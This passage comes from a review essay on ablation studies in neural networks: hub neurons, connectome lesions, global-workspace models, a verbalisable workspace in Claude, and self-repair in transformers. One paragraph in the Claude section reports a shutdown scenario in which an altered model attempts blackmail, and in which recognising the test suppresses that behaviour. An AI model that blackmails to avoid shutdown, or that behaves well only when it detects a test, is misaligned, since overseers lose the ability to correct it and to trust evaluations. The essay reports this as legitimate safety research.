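The hubs were also largely the same from text to text. For each of two models, Zheng and colleagues picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree in an average graph, and nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every individual text. They interpret these neurons as a default network, similar to the stable core of connections that neuroscientists find in the brain.

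Some of the hubs may instead be massive activations, which also occupy the same few dimensions on every input. Suppose two dimensions vary independently by about 1 on 99 tokens, but both equal 100 on the first token. Their correlation over all 100 tokens is about 0.99, because the extreme token dominates it. Mean-ablating the hubs would help test this explanation, because it leaves massive activations almost unchanged. Massive activations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the most active neurons should include the largest of these dimensions, and removing those neurons did less harm than removing the hubs.

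Removing the lowest-ranked neurons was much less harmful. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the 10 per cent with the lowest degree in a middle layer lowered accuracy by 2.86 per cent, and zeroing 25 per cent lowered it by 11.73 per cent. Low degree was therefore a useful sign that a neuron was dispensable, but together these neurons still contributed to accuracy.

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, found the same order in two models that answer questions about images. They calculated a neuron's degree as

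*d*ᵢ = the sum of |*r*ᵢⱼ| over the other neurons *j* in the layer,

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between neurons *i* and *j*. In the terms used above, this is a strength. For each question, they zeroed the 1 per cent of neurons in a layer with the highest degree, the 1 per cent with the highest activation, or a random 1 per cent. On questions about both photographs and computer-generated scenes, removing the neurons with the highest degree lowered accuracy the most. The effect was largest around layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and at layer 0, the earliest, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

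He and colleagues also tested whether the connection between two hubs mattered. They took a strongly correlated pair of neurons and replaced one neuron's activation with the other's, which did little harm. A random replacement did moderate harm, and using the other neuron's activation with its sign reversed did the most. They conclude that the relation between the two activations matters. But if two neurons usually have similar values, copying one to the other barely changes anything, while reversing the sign changes a lot. This order may therefore just reflect how far each replacement moved the neuron from its normal value.

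In both studies, removing hubs did more damage than removing the same number of random or highly active neurons from the same layer. It is less clear that the hubs' connections were the reason. He et al. note that their graph is not a wiring diagram, so removing a hub doesn't necessarily cut a route between the neurons it correlates with. Many neurons may follow the same signal, and the hub may simply be the one that follows it most closely.

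### Matching the number of lost connections

In a simulated network of spiking neurons, the connections carry signals, and an experimenter can count how many connections each removal destroys. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* reports that removing the 7.5 per cent of excitatory neurons with the most connections reduced coherence, but that removing an equal number of connections at random caused most of the same loss. The two removals differed much more in their effect on the network's response to a brief stimulus.

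In the intact network, activity peaked at about 50 spikes per second per neuron, around 50 milliseconds after the stimulus began. Removing random neurons lowered the peak slightly. Removing random connections, as many as the hubs had, lowered it to about 38 spikes per second. Removing the hubs lowered it to about 10 spikes per second and delayed it to about 100 milliseconds. The network then responded much like a similar one with evenly spread connections, which never had strong hubs and peaked at about 12 spikes per second after the same delay.

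Neither control fully matches the hub removal, because removing random neurons deletes fewer connections and removing random connections deletes no neurons. A stricter control would remove the same number of random neurons and then enough random connections to make up the difference. Still, the large gap between 38 and 10 is good evidence that the arrangement of the connections matters when a signal has to spread quickly through the whole network.

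### Killing neurons in a worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists have mapped its connectome, the full set of connections between them. Bacik, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Flow-based network analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, used this map to simulate the removal of each of 279 neurons. They modelled signals as spreading along the connections like ink, and looked for groups of neurons in which the signals stayed longer than expected. They counted a removal as disruptive if it greatly changed these groups.

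A neuron's connectivity only partly predicted how disruptive its removal would be. Removing AVAL or AVAR, the neurons with the most incoming and outgoing connections, was among the most disruptive changes. But so was removing any of several motor neurons that coordinate movement, whose connections have few alternative routes. After removing either DD3, which is one of these motor neurons, or SMDDR, no division resembling the original six groups remained. Motor neurons of DD3's kind were not marginal on every measure, since their median PageRank, a directed relative of eigenvector centrality, was about five times that of the whole network.

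A change in how simulated ink spreads need not change how a worm moves. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues made predictions about movement itself and tested them in living worms. They used control theory, which studies how inputs can steer a system. In their model, a matrix *A* describes the connections, *B* shows which neurons receive the stimulus, and *C* picks out the muscles. The number of muscles that the stimulus can steer independently is

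rank [*CB*, *CAB*, *CA*²*B*, …].

Each further term adds effects that pass through one more step in the network, and the rank counts how many of the resulting patterns are independent. If deleting a neuron lowers the rank, the model predicts that the worm needs that neuron to move normally. The rank falls only if the remaining routes cannot provide equally independent control, so deleting a hub may leave it unchanged, while deleting a neuron with few connections can lower it.

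The model predicted a role for PDB, a neuron whose function nobody had established. When the researchers killed it with a laser, worms lost much of their normal preference for one side in deep bends. The model also predicted that killing DD4, DD5 or DD6 individually would affect movement, but that killing any one of the other three DD motor neurons would not. In the experiments, killing DD4 or DD5 affected movement of the rear of the body, while killing DD2 or DD3 did not.

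DD3 is a useful test case because removing it was so disruptive in Bacik and colleagues' simulation. The two results are compatible because the simulation didn't predict any particular movement. But they show why a measure of connectivity should account for the outputs that the task depends on. Yan and colleagues' test is also stronger because it included neurons they expected to be dispensable, although they killed only a few kinds of neuron.

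### Disconnecting a human brain hub

The best evidence on human hubs comes from surgery. Many neuroscientists regard the anterior (front) temporal lobe as a hub that combines a person's knowledge of word meanings. In 2023 Zsuzsanna Kocsis and colleagues described two patients whose treatment required surgeons to disconnect this area on the left side. Electrodes recorded activity in other parts of the brain while the patients did a speech task, minutes before and after the disconnection.

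Activity in frontal and auditory areas changed immediately, which suggests that these areas had depended on the hub. Some of the changes appeared to compensate for the loss, but only partly. Unlike an artificial network with fixed weights, a brain may begin to adjust its connections within minutes, so even these early recordings may not isolate the effect of the loss.

The study included only two patients, so the results may not apply to other people. It also had no matched control, because surgeons can't disconnect a less connected area of the same size just for comparison. The recordings therefore show that losing this area has immediate effects elsewhere, but not that its many connections made those effects larger than usual.

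### How few neurons a simulated fly needs

An alternative to removing hubs is to search for the smallest set of neurons that still performs a task. *ApproxBrain* does this in a published simulation of fruit fly walking that contains 4,604 neurons. A set of 148 was enough to produce an adequate walking rhythm in all 32 test runs. It consisted of the neuron that receives the command to walk, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons, which pass signals between other neurons.

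Each of the three interneurons was necessary in the reduced circuit. Deleting any one lowered the rhythm score by 0.912 on average, as much as deleting all three, and every simulation run failed. Runs also failed when one was replaced with its partner of the same type on the other side of the body. Adding 73 random neurons to the 148 made hardly any difference.

The full network may not need all three. Some searches ended with a circuit that lacked one of the interneurons but included a fourth one. With this substitute, the rhythm score fell by only 0.078 instead of 0.912. The ablation effect Δ(*c* | *S*) is large when *S* is the 4,456 neurons already removed, but Δ(*c*) may be small because the full network still contains the substitute.

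A larger simulation covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, with 176,422 neurons and about 25.9 million connections. The search always kept the 18,752 sensory and motor neurons. With only these neurons, the simulation lost 0.746 of the response score and failed every run. Adding 93 chosen neurons reduced the loss to 0.462, which passed only because the test allowed a loss of up to 0.5. A response close to the original required many more neurons. Even so, removing 62,844 neurons chosen by the search caused a loss of only 0.0069, whereas removing the same number at random caused an average loss of 0.727.

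The choice of neurons clearly mattered much more than their number. But *ApproxBrain* compares its choices with random removal, not with removal by degree, so these results don't show whether the neurons it kept were hubs. The results also come from simplified simulations, so they don't show what a living fly needs.

### When connectivity predicts necessity

Hubs are most likely to be necessary when a task requires a signal to spread through most of the network, as in the spiking simulation, or when all the relevant routes pass through them. Otherwise, whether a hub is necessary can depend more on how many routes bypass it than on how many connections it has.

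Delahunt, Maia and Kutz (2018), in *Built to Last*, weakened the signals from some of the neurons in a simulation of a moth's sense of smell, then retrained the network with five puffs of odour. The network recovered its full response after damage of up to about 25 per cent to the receptor neurons in the antennae, but only up to about 8 per cent to the projection neurons that carry the signal further into the brain. The damaged projection neurons probably had fewer others to take their place, because hundreds of receptor neurons respond to any given odour, while only about five excitatory projection neurons leave each cluster where the receptor signals arrive.

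A hub can also be irrelevant because the task doesn't use its connections. In one version of a smaller, 2,488-neuron fly model in *ApproxBrain*, the 72 neurons that received the stimulus or drove the muscles reproduced about 95 per cent of the response by themselves. The other 2,416 were dispensable for it, however well connected they were.

Different tasks may require different neurons, even in the same network. *ApproxBrain* ran the same search on the walking simulation with two scores. Besides the command neuron and the motor neurons, the search kept ten neurons when the score was the average rhythm of the active motor neurons, and four when it was the number of motor neurons that kept a rhythm. Only 3 of the 11 different neurons in these two sets appeared in both, although the wiring was the same and so every neuron had the same degree and betweenness. Some of the difference may come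 from the search and not the task, because the 148-neuron circuit meets the first score with only three neurons besides the command and motor neurons.

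## Removing a shared workspace

Some networks are designed so that their modules communicate through one central part. The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of consciousness that Bernard Baars set out in 1988 and that Stanislas Dehaene and other neuroscientists later developed. In this theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work largely in parallel and in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for reasoning, speech and action, when it enters a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts it to the other processors. Whether this also explains subjective experience is widely disputed.

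### A workspace with and without a way around it

He and Wu's main model has 6.9 million parameters and answers questions about small worlds of four objects, four people and four places. One module reads only the records of who holds what, another reads only the records of where each person is, and two others read no records. The model runs four rounds of messages. In each round, the two readers look up records, guided partly by the latest broadcast, and then every module writes a message of 640 numbers. The output layer can't read the workspace, so a fact that the answering module lacks can affect the answer only if that module uses the broadcast.

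Four trained copies correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions that needed both sets of records. With the broadcast set to zero, accuracy fell by 69 to 78 points, to between 21 and 27 per cent. This is below the 46 to 53 per cent that, by He and Wu's calculation, an ideal predictor could still get right from the question and the answering module's own records.

Suppose the question is where the football is, and the module receives only the locations of the four people. For each group of names, the data include only three of the 24 possible ways to assign four objects to four people. The football therefore has at most three possible holders, and sometimes the same person holds it in two of the three assignments. A predictor that has learned these assignments can beat the 25 per cent accuracy expected if all four people were equally likely to hold the football.

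The trained models had little opportunity to learn such a guess, because the broadcast was always on during training on these questions and the test used new worlds. Without the broadcast, they scored about as well as random guessing among four places. He and Wu conclude that training made the models more dependent on the workspace than the architecture required. That is true by their measure, but much of the gap may reflect how much information about the test is built into the ideal predictor.

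In four copies with less training, He and Wu replaced the broadcast with zeros, an average, or the broadcast from another input. All three methods left between 108 and 140 of 512 answers correct, so the low scores aren't due to zeros being an unnatural input. The choice of replacement mattered more on questions that one module could answer alone. Zeros and averages changed few of those scores, but a broadcast from another input reduced the number of correct answers by up to 76, probably because it sent the module to the wrong record.

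By contrast, in the model with the nearly idle workspace, where one module read all the records, zeroing the broadcast changed none of the 2,048 answers. The number of correct answers fell to 2,017 only when He and Wu also zeroed a second signal, which gives the modules the topic of the question. However, the output layer in this design also reads the workspace, and zeroing the workspace there reduced the number of correct answers by 405. The output layer therefore relied on the workspace, although the modules didn't need it to communicate.

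A network may also learn to depend on its workspace when its wiring doesn't require it. In another version, the answering module could read both sets of records on the questions that needed both, so it could have answered them alone. Four such models still lost 75 points on average when He and Wu zeroed the broadcast. Models trained on these questions from the start, rather than on single lookups first, also came to depend on it.

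### One question with three possible answers

Zeroing the broadcast can't show what the modules use it for. The first module might send the name of the person who holds the football, and the second might then look up where that person is. Or the first module might compute the football's location, using locations from an earlier broadcast, and the second might only pass the answer on. In either case, the model fails without the broadcast.

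To distinguish these cases, He and Wu transplanted a packet between runs on two inputs. In the first input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They ran the model on the first input but replaced one packet from the first module with the packet that module had written for the second input. The table shows how many answers of each kind the model gave over 2,048 such cases.

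| What the answering module does | Answer in the example | Before the transplant | After the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the packet | Room | 2,006 | 15 |
| Passes on the second input's answer | Kitchen | 17 | 20 |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital | 9 | 1,990 |
| Something else | Another place | 16 | 23 |

"Hospital" is wrong for both inputs, and the model can reach it only by combining the holder from the second input with the locations from the first. Bill's location had to differ between the inputs. If he had been in the hospital in both, the model would have produced "hospital" whether it looked him up in the first input or passed on the second input's answer.

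To check the test, He and Wu built two small networks that could only pass an answer on and two that had to look it up. The transplant identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases. They then trained two models in which the first module could read everything. In one, they scrambled the answering module's records during training, so only the first module could work out the answer.

Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly with the workspace, but only 45 and 121 without it. Ablation alone would have given much the same result for each. After the transplant, the first gave the passed-on answer in 511 of 512 cases, and the second gave the looked-up answer in all 512. A workspace can thus be necessary even when only one module does the reasoning. Four models also mostly passed answers on, although their records were unreliable in only a quarter of the training examples.

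Two further interventions showed that the packet acts in the main models by changing which record the answering module looks up. Each module selects records with a query, a set of numbers that it compares with every record. He and Wu left the transplanted packet in place but restored the answering module's original query in the last round, and the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original packet and inserted only the altered query, they reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. Random changes of the same size to the query left 93 to 97 per cent of the transplant's effect intact.

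### A workspace with a second route

The model with two routes between its knowledge-holding modules is the clearest case of a channel that is used but replaceable. Transplants showed that both trained copies of the model were using the workspace, but they lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when it was zeroed.

The choice of replacement explains part of this mismatch. When He and Wu inserted the broadcast from another input instead of zeros, the same two models lost 96 and 84 answers. Both had trained with the workspace switched off half the time, so they had learned to answer through the second route when it was zeroed. A broadcast from another input lacked the zeros that indicated the workspace was off.

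Transplanting a single packet had moved 76 and 134 outputs to the looked-up answer. Replacing the packets from three rounds moved 158 and 211, and a transplant into the second route moved 171 and 123. The models evidently used both routes. With both set to zero, only 120 and 147 answers remained correct, compared with 364 and 363 in the intact models. In a companion experiment, He and Wu added the second route with its weights at zero and never switched the workspace off, and those models hardly used the second route.

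The same transplant can work in an ordinary transformer, where researchers can't block every other path for the information. In a test by He and Wu, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to name an object's owner and then, in the next turn, find that person's locker code in a table. Replacing the residual stream at the name with one from another input raised the number of looked-up answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Mean-ablating everything that later tokens could read from the name lowered accuracy only from 100 to 69 out of 128, so the model had other ways to find the owner. For this test, He and Wu needed a task in which they knew in advance which token carried the information.

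### Removing a self-model

Another kind of module can monitor a workspace. In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained small agents to act in a grid world by imitating correct decisions. Their workspace has four slots and broadcasts its contents to the part that chooses actions. One type of agent also has a self-model, which receives a summary of the broadcast, the agent's memory state and its intended action. The self-model helps the agent estimate its confidence.

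Removing the self-model left task performance largely intact, but the agent's confidence no longer distinguished correct decisions from mistakes. Phua measured this as the probability that an agent is more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about whether a decision is correct. Phua compares the result to blindsight, in which people with brain damage respond correctly to things they report not seeing.

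The loss of calibration is unsurprising, because the design makes confidence depend on the self-model. The agent's continued ability to act well is more informative. An experimenter who scored only its actions would have concluded that the self-model was unnecessary.

When Phua removed the workspace altogether, measures of whether information was available across the agent collapsed. The effect of removing only some of the slots is less clear, because the abstract describes it as gradual but the introduction reports similar values for every capacity above zero. In agents without a self-model, the workspace also broadcast noise along with the signal, which made the agents fragile. Adding the self-model's design made them more robust, but they stayed robust with the self-model switched off, so Phua does not credit the self-model alone.

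### A workspace inside Claude

Today's large language models may develop something like a workspace during training, though nobody designed one into them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for one in the company's Claude models. They started from the idea that the contents of a workspace can be put into words.

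Let *h* be the residual stream at one token in some layer, and *h*′ the stream in the final layer at the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues computed

*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. This matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, gives the average effect of a small change in *h* on the final stream. A second matrix, *W*, turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each row of *WJ* is therefore a direction in the stream that belongs to one token. Moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later.

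There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions can cover the entire stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore defined the J-space as the points reachable by adding positive amounts of only a few directions, usually at most 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has meaningful content from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. About 25 directions are typically active at a time, and they account for no more than 10 per cent of the variance in the stream.

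A small share of the variance can still have a large influence. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 has to work out that the animal is a spider. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the stream, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

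This resembles the football test because the exchange introduces the ant and the model still has to compute the number of legs. However, the direction for "ant" might already contain a little of the direction for "6", in which case the model would only be passing on an answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. This exchange took effect later in the network than exchanging the animals, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes the number.

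They also tested directions for the unspoken step that they had found without using *J*. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, while exchanging the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they held the J-space fixed while exchanging the remainder, the figure fell to 6 per cent. Most of the remainder's effect had therefore depended on later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

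### Whether the J-space is widely connected

A workspace should also be readable by many parts of the network. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into each MLP block and compared the size of each output with that for random directions. In the middle layers, J-space directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as those for random directions, while the directions in which individual neurons write produced outputs about the same size as those for random directions.

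The definition makes some of this likely. A direction qualifies because later layers respond to it in a way that affects the output, so one would expect the next block to respond to it more than to a random direction. The researchers also acknowledge that feeding in a direction by itself is artificial.

Their ablation of attention heads is better evidence. They used the weights to select the 1 per cent of heads in these layers that most strongly and faithfully copied J-space directions from one token to another. Zeroing those heads changed the most likely next token at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads from the same layers. But it made the model much worse at naming a concept, such as "lightning", that the researchers had added to the stream while the model read a message. When asked whether it detected a thought, the model named the concept 54 per cent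 of the time with the selected heads intact and 9 per cent without them. Removing the random heads did not lower the rate.

### What survives without the J-space

Removing the J-space is harder than removing a module because its active directions change from token to token. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten strongest directions and set the stream's projection onto each to zero, over a narrower or wider band of layers. They left a direction in place if its token was among the intact model's ten most likely next words, because removing it might simply have stopped the model from writing its answer.

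They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks, counting GSM8K with and without written working as two.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or none, even in its heaviest form | MMLU, finding the odd one out, answering a question by copying from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Score well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-step questions, analogies, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
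| Much less harm with written working than without | GSM8K |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is needed for flexible reasoning but not for more automatic processing. The GSM8K results fit this account, since writing out the steps leaves the model with less to hold internally.

The form of the answer might also explain much of this pattern. All five tasks that survived ask the model to choose, label or copy, while those that collapsed ask it to produce an answer. MMLU and the trivia questions both test knowledge, yet only MMLU survived. The layer-removal and pruning experiments also found that damaged models are often better at picking a right answer than writing one. The ablation may also affect writing directly, because the directions represent words that the model may use later, and the ablation spared only those it was about to use next. GSM8K is evidence against the simplest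 form of this objection, because performance held up better on the version that required more writing.

An experiment with Spanish text avoids the problem by keeping the passage the same and changing the task. The word "Spanish" was active in the J-space during four kinds of task, and Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "French". When asked to name the language, the model now said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Over eight passages, the replacement changed nearly every answer in the first two tasks and few in the other two. The model therefore depended on the word in only two of the four tasks. The form of the answer can't be the main explanation for this difference, because continuing the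 passage requires more writing than naming its language.

The controls vary in strength. Comparison with Haiku's scores helps show how large the losses are, but a smaller model is not a matched control for an ablation. For two-step questions and ordinary text, Gurnee and colleagues also removed random directions. This control is fair only if it changes the stream about as much as the main ablation does. In a stream of 5,000 dimensions, ten random directions contain on average 0.2 per cent of the squared length.

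Gurnee and colleagues did match the size of the change when they asked models to narrate their stream of consciousness. Removing J-space directions left the replies coherent but made them detached and mechanical, whereas other changes of equal size had little effect. The same happened when the models described another person's experience, so the effect wasn't specific to reports about themselves. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences.

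Removing only a few selected directions can also reveal behaviour that the intact model doesn't show. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The intact model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model remarked that the situation was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was evidently one reason the intact model did not attempt blackmail, but not the only one, because the altered model still did not attempt it in the other 167 runs.

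A model may depend on a workspace for a task it can still do after J-space ablation. Each J-space direction belongs to a single token, so an idea that takes more than one token to write, such as "prompt injection", has no direction of its own, and the model could carry it in a form that the ablation misses. He and Wu also argue that a workspace found inside the residual stream shares that stream with all the model's other computations, so redundant routes may remain open. They could list every route between the modules in their own main model, but nobody can yet do this for Claude.

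## How other components make up for a removed one

He and Wu's two-route models answered nearly as well without the workspace, because the second route could replace it. Ordinary language models behave similarly, although nobody built a second route into them. When an experimenter removes an attention head, later components' outputs often change, and the right answer loses less support than the head had provided. Researchers call this self-repair, which is a slightly misleading name because the weights stay the same and the whole change happens within one forward pass.

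### Direct and total effects

At the end of a transformer, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size and compares it with a direction for each word, which gives the word's logit. The stream is a sum of everything the components have written, so the logit is a sum too:

logit = (*c*₁·*w* + *c*₂·*w* + …) / *S*,

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the components' outputs, *w* is the word's direction and *S* is the size of the stream.

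The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the logit when everything else, including *S*, keeps its original value. The total effect is the change in the logit when later components recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

Suppose a head adds 3 units to the right answer's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 1. The direct effect is −3 and the total effect is −1, so

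self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2.

Later parts of the network supplied the other 2 units, and they could have done so in different ways:

- A later head that normally adds nothing now adds 2.
- A later component that normally subtracts 2 in response to the head's signal stops doing so.
- The stream gets shorter without the head, so the final rescaling enlarges what remains.

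In the second case, the head's contribution in the intact model was only 1 unit after the later subtraction. The ablation measured that correctly, and no other component took over the head's function. Much of the disagreement about self-repair is over how often such cases occur.

The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. If removing the head causes a drop of 5 units, more than its direct effect, then later components worked less well without its output. This is common in early layers, whose components mostly prepare information for later ones and add little to the answer directly.

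### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first clear case of such compensation came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small names the recipient of something. In one example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences, with an average difference of 3.56.

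To find heads with a direct effect, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement reach the final scores only along paths without other attention heads. Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, strongly supported the right name. (The numbering starts at zero, so L9H6 is in the tenth layer.) They called these heads name movers because the heads copy whichever name they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the input name was among each head's five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

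"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) studied name movers, the attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When these heads were mean-ablated, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the name. The paper calls these backup name movers. A researcher who looks for the mechanism by removing heads may therefore find one that the intact model hardly uses.

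Two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, attended to names in the same way but lowered the names' scores. These heads turned out to be important for explaining self-repair.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had backup heads because it was trained with dropout. Dropout removes random activations during training, so the network benefits from spare components. However, in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout.

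The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one attention layer or MLP block at a time by replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then compared every later layer's direct contribution to the model's top-ranked word with and without the ablation.

Ablating a layer should lower the logit of the predicted token by at least the layer's direct contribution to it, and by more if later layers depend on that layer. "The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found a smaller drop for most prompts and layers. In the paper's examples, one later attention layer greatly increased its contribution after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

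The later MLP blocks also responded. Many of them normally lowered the score of the model's favoured word, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The balance between attention layers taking over and MLP blocks subtracting less changed with depth. Later layers responded most predictably when McGrath and colleagues removed attention layer 23 of 32. The size of that layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variation in the response. Nearly all of the response came from MLP blocks subtracting less. The Hydra comparison fits poorly at that depth because no other attention layer was taking over.

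### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, head L10H7. This head lowers the score of a word the model is already about to predict. Cody Rushing, a member of the team, had independently found the same mechanism while studying backup behaviour.

In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the score of "Mary", and L10H7 then lowers it somewhat. Without the name movers, "Mary" is a weaker prediction, so L10H7 lowers its score less. The score therefore falls by less than the name movers had added, even if no other head starts to copy the name.

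This explains only part of the self-repair on the task, because the backup name movers' outputs also change. But it provides a specific mechanism that operates in the intact model and looks like compensation under ablation.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath's team removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, which they ran on up to a million tokens of ordinary text each. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and focused on the 2 per cent of tokens to which that head contributed most.

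Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the right word scored higher without the head. For some heads, there was no visible relationship between how much they contributed to the right word's score on a token and how much that score fell when they were removed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

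They did identify two causes. The first is the final rescaling, or normalisation. If *S*′ is the size of the stream after the ablation and nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × direct effect.

Suppose the right word has a logit of 20, of which the head contributes 3, and removing the head shortens the stream by 5 per cent. The remaining 17 units become 17/0.95, or about 17.9, so the logit falls by 2.1 instead of 3, although no other component has changed its output. The stream tends to get shorter because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, while a replacement from unrelated text usually does not.

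Pythia-160M makes it possible to isolate the effect of normalisation, because the attention heads and MLP block in each layer run in parallel and only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Removing such a head still produced self-repair, and zeroing its output sometimes raised the correct word's score. For another last-layer head, the residual stream's norm fell on about 91 per cent of the selected tokens when the head's output was replaced with a resampled one, 99 per cent when it was replaced with the mean, and 100 per cent when it was replaced with zero.

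Rushing and Nanda found that, across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because they limited the percentage for each token to between 0 and 100, as the unlimited values were too extreme to average. They note that the result could partly arise because normalisation more than replaced the head's whole contribution in about 30 per cent of cases. The figure is also a share of the head's direct effect, not of the self-repair, though they sometimes describe it as the latter.

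The second cause of self-repair is a small number of neurons in the last MLP block. When Rushing and Nanda removed one head from Llama-7B, the most helpful of the block's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. In the Pythia and GPT-2 models they examined, the most helpful neurons had usually been lowering the right word's score, and lowered it less after the removal. Which neurons helped most varied between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16 per cent of the tokens with the most self-repair.

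Self-repair is a bigger problem for measuring how much each head contributes to a circuit than for finding which heads belong to it. Some heads contribute so much more than others that they would still stand out if self-repair halved their measured effects. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified, and a head would look unused if the network fully compensated for its removal. Rushing and Nanda recommend either keeping the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

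### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair has a single explanation. Researchers had usually removed a signal entirely and looked at what changed. That method can't distinguish a spare component that switches on when the signal is gone from one whose output always depends on the signal's strength, so the study varied the signal gradually.

The main experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false counterpart that differed in one fact. The score was the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model, giving just one or two neurons the values they had on the counterpart statement reduced the score by 53 to 57 per cent.

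The strength of the signal in such a neuron is its dose. If the neuron's value is *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its counterpart, and *m* is the midpoint between them, then setting the neuron to *v* gives

dose = (*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *m*).

A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the value from the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one:

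| Value given to the neuron | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Zero ablation would push the model towards "false" on both statements, twice as strongly as the false statement normally does, rather than remove this neuron's signal. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average but not on every pair, because the same distance from the midpoint has a larger relative effect when the neuron's two values are close together.

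The next step was to measure how much a later component contributed at each dose. The experimenters gave that component the value it would have on the opposite statement, with the dose applied there too, and recorded how far the score fell. They found that, between doses of −1 and 1, the results lay close to a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × dose.

"Own" is a component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and "gain" is how much that contribution changes with the signal. A component with a positive gain is called a relay, and one with a negative gain is called a counterweight because it contributes less to the right verdict as the signal for that verdict gets stronger.

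For one neuron in Gemma, the line fitted on true statements has an own value of −0.33 and a gain of −0.73. The neuron lowers the score by 1.06 in the intact model, where the dose is 1, and by 0.33 at the neutral dose. At a dose of −1, it raises the score by 0.40. The neuron follows the same rule at all three doses. A researcher who compared the intact model with the neutral dose would see 0.73 units of apparent self-repair, most of which is the neuron's usual opposition becoming weaker.

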